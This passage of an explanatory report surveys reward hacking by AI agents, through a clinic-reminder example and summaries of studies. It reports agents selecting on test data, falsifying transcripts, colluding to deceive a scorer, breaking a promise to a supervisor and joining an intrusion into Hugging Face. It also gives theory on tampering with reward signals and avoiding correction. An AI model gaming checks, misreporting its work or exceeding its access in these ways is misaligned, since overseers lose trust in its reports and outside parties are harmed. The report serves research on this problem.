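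The theorem is correct in its setting but proves less than the claim suggests. It compares the agent with the best possible use of the same effort, and the difference can be small. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between booking appointments and explaining them to patients. Both matter equally, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the time spent. The ideal is 5 hours each, for a total quality of 4.47. If the evaluator scores only the bookings, and the agent gives equal weight to this score and to total quality, it spends 8 hours on bookings and 2 on explanations. Total quality is then 4.24, about 5% below the ideal.

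Effort in this model can never do harm, because the model has no action like cancelling a booking that a patient would have kept. The agent therefore always produces more value than no agent would. The model shows that some neglect of whatever nobody scores is inevitable, which is a much weaker result than showing that the agent leaves people worse off.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator ignores whole dimensions, although the stated assumption allows any kind of summary. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score is the worst case because it compresses everything into one number. But in their model, what people want is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, so a score with the right weights would lead the agent to the ideal division of effort. It may be impossible in practice to construct such a score for a realistic task, which is a good reason to expect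 distortion, but the theorem does not establish that difficulty.

They also argue that agents with more tools will hack more severely. Every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of things to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation budgets probably won't keep up. This is plausible, but the proof assumes that distortion always grows as the evaluated share shrinks, which their earlier theorem does not show. Many of the unchecked interactions may matter very little, and one check at the end, such as whether the patient saw a doctor, can cover many of them.

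### When is an imperfect proxy good enough?

Most proxies are imperfect, but many are useful. OpenAI says that imperfect measures often work well, even in its account of the boat race. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine flawed cases, and true reward did not fall in four of them.

The theory explains how an almost correct objective can still lead to good results. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a higher score still brings a real, if smaller, benefit. When the agent optimises only mildly, it may stop before further optimisation reduces true value, as the clinic's agent does if it only sends reminders. And when the agent must choose from a short list of policies, a simplified objective may still rank them all correctly. Developers can try to secure some of these conditions by limiting how hard an agent optimises, as a later section describes.

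Good correlation is the least dependable of these defences, because people measure it on past behaviour. The clinic could check ten years of records and find that doctors always saw more patients in months with fewer missed appointments. That correlation would be real, but if no receptionist had ever cancelled a booking to improve the figures, the clinic couldn't learn from it that cancellations might become a problem.

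## How does repeated feedback mislead an agent?

Training a model on a flawed score can make it worse, but repeated feedback can also mislead an agent whose model doesn't change. The agent uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one, so over many rounds it favours whatever scores well. A high score may be luck, or the attempt may have made something worse that nobody measures. In some loops, the agent never measures the outcome and relies on its own account of its progress.

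### The best of twenty identical messages

Suppose the clinic's agent writes 20 versions of its reminder and sends each one to 400 patients. The wording makes no difference, and on average 80% of patients come whichever version they receive. The attendance the agent measures will still vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. Any single wording is about as likely to land above 80% as below it. But the agent picks the highest of the 20 results, and that one will almost certainly be above 80%.

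To find out how far above, divide each error by 2 points, so that the errors roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Let φ(z) be the density of that distribution and Φ(z) the probability that one error is below z. For the largest of n errors to equal z, one of them must equal z and the other n − 1 must be lower. The average of the largest error is therefore

E[largest] = ∫ z × n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

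For n = 20 this comes to 1.87, so the winning message looks 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points better than it is. The agent would typically report attendance of nearly 84%.

| Wordings tried | Average apparent lead of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Testing the winning message as if it were the only one tried doesn't correct for having picked it from 20. The measured rate for any one wording has about a 2% chance of being more than two standard errors above its true rate, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is 37%.

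This luck can look like learning in the agent's log. If the agent tries the wordings one after another, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. These chances add up to 2.6 over the 19 wordings after the first, so a typical log will show two or three improvements.

Testing the winning message on a fresh sample removes the exaggeration. Each measured result is the true attendance plus an error, and the agent chose the winner partly because that message's error was large. If the agent sends the same message to 400 new patients, the new error is independent of that choice and averages zero, so the expected result is again 80%, still with a standard error of 2 points. This works only if the agent doesn't select again. If it retests its five favourites and reports the best of the new results, it will exaggerate by 2.3 points on average.

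The agent may still be right to use the winning message. Suppose the wordings' true effects differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The formula from the previous section gives k = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so only a fifth of the winner's lead is real. The best of 20 messages would appear about 4.2 points better than average, but its true advantage would be about 0.8 points. The clinic would gain a little by using it, but would be disappointed if it had planned for 4.2 points.

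### Choosing which result to report

Machine learning researchers guard against this problem by dividing their data. They fit models on a training set, compare them on a validation set, and use a test set once, at the end, as a fresh sample. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two automated researchers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, respect this division. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. They had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that the systems could not have seen it before.

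Each system has a step that chooses which of its experiments to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidate projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test set would choose the same project both times.

| Project chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
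|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| The same project, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| The same project, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore selected partly on the test set, so the test scores they reported were no longer independent measures of performance. The reversal was deliberately extreme, and the experiment does not measure how much such selection inflates the scores in an ordinary paper.

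The systems' choice of metric did not seem to depend on which one gave the better score. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours, and corrupted the test data so that one would give a lower score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when its score was lower. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both measures with one of its own.

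Agent Laboratory chose test problems similarly arbitrarily, taking the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 was more selective. It picked 47% of its problems from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each problem, and 18% when it could not.

Luo and colleagues checked for leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model before the final test, by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. Without leakage, a method should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory had looked at them. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, after testing on a small part of the data or on data it had made up. Agent Laboratory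 also replaced or cut down the data in two runs, and explained in its log that this would make the work faster. Its papers did not mention the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't disclose its changes either.

A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to notice these faults. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find them from the papers alone, it was right 51% of the time, close to guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, so natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

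### When the score really improves

A fresh sample doesn't help when the improvement is real but the objective is wrong. Suppose the clinic's agent rewrites its reminder every week after reading the attendance figures. The first version gives the time of the appointment. Slightly sterner versions bring in slightly more patients, so the agent keeps them, and after two months the message warns that anyone who fails to come may lose their place at the clinic. New patients respond as the earlier ones did. Some of them are frightened enough to stop booking appointments, so they don't appear in the count of missed appointments.

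*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, calls this kind of failure in-context reward hacking. The context is the text the model reads, including the results of its earlier actions. The dissertation traces the failure to the feedback loops that arise when an agent is used in the world. These loops can cause unexpected optimisation with harmful side effects, even without an explicit training signal.

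Feedback can also come from errors in a tool rather than a score, and it can change the agent's methods as well as its messages. In the earlier example, a patient had no mobile number on file. After several such errors, the agent might try the emergency contact's number, only to get its tool to work, and find that the message goes through. If it notes this down as the way to reach patients without mobiles, the errors stop, but relatives start to learn about appointments that patients may have wanted to keep private.

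Optimisation can do damage without changing a model. This happened when Gao, Schulman and Hilton kept the answers that their proxy scored highest. An agent that revises its work over many rounds can optimise for a proxy in a similar way, and each revision may look harmless compared with the one before.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a loop of this kind with essays. One language model wrote an essay, another gave it a score and written advice, and the first repeatedly revised the essay using new advice each time. People also scored the essays, using the same criteria as the evaluating model, so a difference in instructions could not explain any disagreement. The study counted a significant divergence between the two sets of scores as reward hacking. Unlike the dissertation's definition, this one doesn't require a side effect, only that the model score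 the essays higher than people do.

### When an agent judges its own progress

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe the essay result as one in which the evaluator's score rises while quality stagnates or declines. They asked whether such failures come from a poor evaluator or from what the evaluator can see.

Their agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application to attract more users. Each run had six cycles, and in each cycle the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The application kept accepted changes and discarded the rest. A simulator calculated how many users would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear button inviting them to do so, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. Park and Choi kept the agent, its tools and the task the same and compared three evaluators:

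- The first relied on the agent's own report. It accepted any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason.
- The second was a stronger language model that read the pages, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and to reject by default.
- The third checked the simulator and accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. It told the agent the new figures.

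Park and Choi checked at the start of every run that the agent had no access to the simulator. They ran each arrangement three times, for 54 cycles in all. In every cycle, the agent claimed that its change would raise sign-ups, but in 56% of the cycles sign-ups stayed level or fell.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 6 | Accepted changes that did not help | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
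| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements ended well above the starting average of 33.3, because the original pages had obvious faults that the agent corrected early. In the first run that relied on the agent's report, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a testimonial, all commonly recommended for such pages. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent had listed six improvements in its own record.

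The 0% in the table follows from the rule, since the third evaluator could not accept a change that failed to raise sign-ups. The first evaluator was equally certain to accept every change. The agent's 54 claims were predictions, and an agent that edits a page to attract users will naturally say it expects the edit to attract them. The loop is at fault because it records those predictions as results.

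The separate model is therefore the most informative case. It accepted four of ten unhelpful changes and five of eight helpful ones, but these are too few changes to show that it did better than chance. For example, it approved a new introduction with a list of benefits as a clean change, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23. Nothing it could read showed how heavily the simulator penalised page size.

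Park and Choi then gave the agent a task in which success was visible on the page. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The separate model now made no mistakes, and the share of its accepted changes that did not help fell from 44% to zero. In the loop that relied on the agent's report, half the accepted changes still did not help. A judge that reads only the agent's work may be good enough for a task like this one, provided that it actually checks that work.

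The study is a preliminary pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, three runs of each arrangement and simulated users. Their registered plan counted accepting a change as a failure only if the change left sign-ups exactly level. None of the three evaluators would have failed by that definition, because every unhelpful change they accepted on the first task lowered sign-ups. Park and Choi disclose that they widened the definition. They also designed the simulator, so they decided how much plausible changes would differ from effective ones. They defend the simulator by citing large experiments on real websites in which, by some reports, around two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help.

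The simulator is also only a proxy. The separate model rejected a change that removed email verification because it would only add unverified accounts. Sign-ups rose by 7, so Park and Choi had to count this sensible verdict as a mistake. The simulator gave exact figures immediately, whereas the clinic would have to measure attendance with error. If an evaluator at the clinic accepted every measured rise, it would accept about half of the changes that made no difference.

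### A shortcut hidden in the data

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to predict a target from 50 numbers. Each agent received a training set and a public test set, and it could revise its program and check its public score as often as it liked until time ran out. The researchers planted a way to raise the public score that would not work on new data. The score that mattered came from another test set, which they kept hidden from the agent.

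In the first of the three tasks, every record belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

The first term depends on the 50 numbers in x, so a program can learn it. The second is an offset that belongs to entity e and is unrelated to x. Each entity has four records in the training set and one in the public test set, so a program can predict the test target by averaging the four known targets. The learnable part makes up about 40% of the variance in y, the offset 40% and the noise 20%. A model that ignores the offset therefore leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, while the average leaves only about 25%. The hidden set contains new entities, so a program has no known targets to average.

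The second task has no identifiers, but each public record has four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. A program can find the closest copy and repeat its target, but the hidden set has no such copies. In the third task, each label is a coin toss unrelated to the 50 numbers, so no program can be expected to score above 50% on new data, and the honest response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

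Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on these tasks, with 180 planned runs each. Half the runs included a warning that improvements did not count if they relied on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged each run and found reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts.

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
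|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for much of that drop. DeepSeek's increase may be due to chance. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8%.

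The judges called an agent's final program reward hacking if it contained an exploit or showed the expected gap between the public and hidden scores. Their instructions included gaps that arose through "ordinary optimization", so the agent didn't have to intend anything. Agents that weren't given the warning had no instruction against using an entity's other records, and a clinic with returning patients, for example, would want a program that looks at each patient's past attendance. The 54.0% is the more informative figure, because those agents had been told that shortcuts of this kind did not count.

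The rate of reward hacking was 82.5% on the task with shared entities and 72.5% on the one with near-copies, but 16.3% on the coin tosses. The coin-toss figure leaves out some rule-breaking. The public test file contained the correct answers, which the instructions allowed agents to use only through the scoring program, but agents often read them directly and used them to compare models. The judges did not count this alone as reward hacking if the submitted program did not incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on the hidden set, as almost any program does on this task.

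Selection on noise is also harder to detect when the test set is large. The best of 20 unrelated sets of guesses would score about 71% on the smallest public set, which had 20 records, but about 50.7% on the largest, which had 20,000. On the task with the largest set, a judge looking for a gap would see little, even if the agent had used the same method. The two judges also disagreed most on that task, with Claude finding reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 21.0%.

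On the other two tasks, the judges agreed on about 97% of runs, and a third model from a different developer gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. Agreement with people is less certain. Prasad and colleagues had people label 31 mostly difficult runs, and each judge matched them in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. The hidden scores fit the labels well, but the judges had seen those scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

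Many agents recognised that they were taking a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. In 43% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 17%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. The warning changed these descriptions more than it changed the programs. In matched pairs of runs where the agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning, it explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 10% of the runs without the warning and 27% of the runs with it.

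Prasad and colleagues also required agents to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure as they logged it, and to give a reason. In a smaller, earlier trial on a different task, an instruction to keep a log had reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. In the new trial, among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate of reward hacking was 55.6% without these judgments and 56.3% with them.

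## When does an agent act on the measurement instead of the task?

So far the clinic's agent has lowered its count by changing what happens to patients. It could also wait until 12 patients have missed their appointments and then change their bookings from "missed" to "cancelled". The count would fall to zero, but nothing would change for the patients. This is tampering, which means changing the evaluator or its inputs instead of what the evaluator is meant to measure.

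### The box and the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently capable agent that learned its goal from a reward signal would tend to tamper with that signal. They imagine a box whose screen accurately shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

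To plan, the agent has to work out what produces reward. Perhaps reward is the number on the box, or perhaps it is whatever number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between them where they started:

P(box | data) / P(camera | data) = P(box) / P(camera)

An experiment can change this, although more data of the same kind cannot. The agent can write a 1 on a card and hold it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1 while the box still shows a lower number, the box hypothesis is wrong. The test will support the camera hypothesis because the agent's reward is whatever the camera reads.

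Whether the test is worth running depends on the agent's initial beliefs and how far ahead it plans. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of 0.8 a day and the card would earn 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, and a failed test loses the agent a full day's reward. The test risks about 0.8 for a 1% chance of gaining 0.2 a day, which is worthwhile if the agent expects to run for more than about 400 days. If the agent gave the camera hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, it would need to expect to run for about four million days for the test to be worthwhile.

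At the clinic, the agent could run the test by relabeling one missed appointment and checking whether the count falls. If it does, the agent would have a reason to relabel the rest and to stop anyone from correcting the records. Cohen and colleagues think a very capable agent would go much further, because it could always make its future reward slightly more secure by using more resources, which people also need.

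The argument concerns agents that plan in an unfamiliar environment towards a goal they learn from data. It also needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. The experiment is cheap under both hypotheses.
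5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two lead to an agent that people cannot stop. Cohen and colleagues accept that nearly all of them are open to dispute. The third is especially uncertain because nobody knows how to predict which of two equally accurate hypotheses a trained system will favour, and much depends on that choice in the example above. Critics also dispute the initial premise that training produces an agent that plans for reward.

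### Changing the formula or changing the record

An agent could tamper with the clinic's count by rewriting the formula in the weekly report to always return zero, or by relabeling the bookings that go into the formula. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the first reward function tampering and the second input tampering, and shows that they need different remedies.

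They draw a diagram of what can cause what. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing can affect its reward. Even when the diagram shows such a path, the agent may have no use for it, so the diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

A standard agent maximises the total reward it will receive:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

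Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ is the version of the reward function in force at that time. Since the agent's actions can affect later versions, it may gain by changing them. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge all future states by the version in force when it chooses, at time k:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the formula, because it evaluates the result with the old formula, but it can still gain by relabelling the records, since the old formula counts whatever they contain.

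Suppose the clinic again has 30 risky bookings, and 12 of these patients will stay away if the agent does nothing. The middle columns show how many misses the agent expects under three different objectives:

| What the agent does | Formula in force next month | Today's formula | Today's formula, using the agent's beliefs about who came | Patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
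| Sends reminders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Rewrites the formula | 0 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Relabels the 12 misses | 0 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Cancels all 30 beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column bases reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the raw records, a remedy for input tampering that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. An agent that has relabelled 12 bookings still knows that 12 patients stayed away. The remedy works only if the agent sees enough to form accurate beliefs and the reward function can read them correctly, which is itself a hard problem when the agent is a language model.

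The last row shows that removing the incentive to tamper does not repair the objective. If the agent cancels a patient's appointment, the patient has not missed it, even according to the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

Judging plans by the current reward function can also make an agent harder to correct. In one example, an agent moves around a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. A standard agent changes its reward function to reward both and collects everything. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks, because the correction would lead it to collect diamonds, which would score badly under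 its current reward function.

An agent that plans as if its objective will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence the function if reward depends only on the state of the world and the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition could fail at the clinic if patients learned how the formula worked and changed their behaviour. The agent might then alter the formula to influence the patients.

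### Does training make reward the goal?

All these arguments assume an agent that tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning need not produce one, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not represent reward.

Suppose developers reward a model whenever a simulated patient arrives for an appointment. The model might learn to find out why patients stay away and help them. It might also learn that someone calculates a score and that changing the records would raise it. But if it never changed the records during training, it was never rewarded for doing so. A model can know that an action would produce reward without having a reason to take it, just as people often refuse an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be.

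This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning must produce an agent that seeks reward. The agent that kept running to the end of the level after its coin had moved, for example, had plainly not learned to pursue reward. But the objection doesn't apply to agents whose users instruct them to improve a score. The clinic told its agent to reduce the count, so the agent can aim at the count regardless of what its training rewarded.

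Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that working out what the grader (an automatic evaluator) rewards is a strategy that scores well in many different training environments, while a habit such as phoning patients helps in only a few. The more varied the training, the more it may favour the general strategy, especially in models that have learned a lot about how developers train them.

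Developers would also find that strategy hard to remove. They usually correct a wrong goal by training the model on cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. However, a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will adapt its behaviour to each new case and score as well as a model that does what its developers intended.

### When the user and the grader disagree

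Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models serve the grader instead of the user. The two behaviours look identical when the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers made models believe that it rewarded something else.

The researchers trained each model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better. The researchers did not state the difference in the prompt because a model might not believe it or might recognise a test. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that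 users were supposed to prefer.

If R is the rate at which a model uses a certain style, the basic measure is

gap = R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because, when the researchers described only one, models often inferred that the others shared it. A model could then adopt the grader's style to please the user.

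To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please, and the one trained to please the grader favoured it over users by a gap of 81 percentage points. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. If they are right, comparing the gap across two versions of a model is more informative than measuring it in one.

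They then compared four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. The increase in favoring the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

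A further experiment used honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

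| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late snapshot, the odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times as high in the first condition as in the second, compared with about twice as high in the early snapshot. The late snapshot's 87% rate in the first condition was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so most of the difference came from the second condition, where the documents taught the model that the grader wanted honesty. This made the model honest even though the same documents claimed that its developer preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

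Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention any of the tricks these models had learned.

The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from snapshots without pre-release safety training. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In one published example, the late snapshot recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so part of a gap may come from differences in recall rather than in whose preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none adequately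 accounted for the increase.

These results weaken Turner's objection without refuting it. They suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its prediction of what the grader will reward. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, a question the researchers deliberately left open in their definition.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test spent days trying to deceive a scorer that checked less than they thought. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

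The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures skill at attacking software. In each task, the agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the named vulnerability could not be used for such an attack. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, and they put the share at 30–40%. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

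OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a second model would read each run's transcript and disqualify any agent that had found its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained a flag obtained illegitimately. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

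The agents therefore put much of their effort into a problem that did not exist, looking for ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. At least 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of commands, though every case it found was a small trial. When the agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter transcripts, they always meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not a person.

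A low-risk experiment might have corrected their belief, but a single agent could not easily run one. Submitting an improper flag would have risked the agent's only score, and the agent would no longer have been running when the result came. Cohen and colleagues' fourth assumption was therefore false for each agent alone. The agents partly overcame this by working as a group. Some set up signals to send the others information about the scorer after they had submitted, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own task.

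Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems. METR found that they recognised this as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how they were scored. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Both motives may have been present, since OpenAI also describes how agents asked one another on 8 July, before the intrusion, for published material about the tests. But METR's account better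 explains why so many agents joined in. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect a solution, and they lost interest when the intrusion revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

METR's conclusion also has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the two models involved. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

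The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the runs used to train the research model. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing its outputs, but it found a way to access the program, copied it and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common during one of the runs, especially when an agent's expected tools did not work.

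Turner's account could explain much of this. Training had rewarded the agents for looking for ways around blocked tasks, and they did the same on ExploitGym tasks they could not complete. But that habit alone does not explain why they reasoned so much about what the scorer would check. That reasoning looks more like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, although their instructions also included a statement that the method mattered.

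Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, rather than simply maximising their own score. Many of these agents, however, believed they were already poisoned and had nothing to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks this training led them to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone.

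## How often do agents exploit flawed objectives in tests?

A single incident, even one that involved about 700 agents, can't show how common this behaviour is. To find out, researchers give many agents the same tasks and count how often they exploit the scoring. Some models never did so in one test, while others did so in every run of another test. These results come from different models and from tests that measure different things.

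### A shortcut beside an honest route

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when they could do the work honestly. It covers four kinds of work, including finding a fault in a large log and making a program run faster. Each kind has six steps, which agents attempt separately or in chains. Agents are instructed to produce the finished work and are told nothing about cheating or monitoring.

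Software scores each run twice, once by recomputing the answer to check the agent's, and once by searching the record of commands and files for exploits. A run can therefore have the right answer and still contain an exploit. Exploits include copying leaked answers, changing the evaluator, skipping required steps and tailoring the work to visible checks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a log for certain records but copied the answers from grading data it found nearby. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures instead of training the model it was reporting on.

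Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial text training as R1-Zero. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The difference in exploit rates is good evidence that this later training matters, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two training processes also differed in other ways.

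Thaman then hardened the environment by removing the grading data, protecting the grader's files, randomising intermediate results and verifying each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), so the agents could usually do the work without the shortcuts. Hardening mostly removes the chance to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents became less inclined to do it.

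Some of the figures are inconsistent. Thaman describes the 6.5% as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 models' individual rates average 4.6%. The confidence intervals also imply about 275 observations per model. If these were split evenly among the four kinds of work, a single exploit in one kind would give it a rate of about 1.5%, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3%. Large gaps, such as the one between the DeepSeek models, are therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

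### When cheating is the only way to pass

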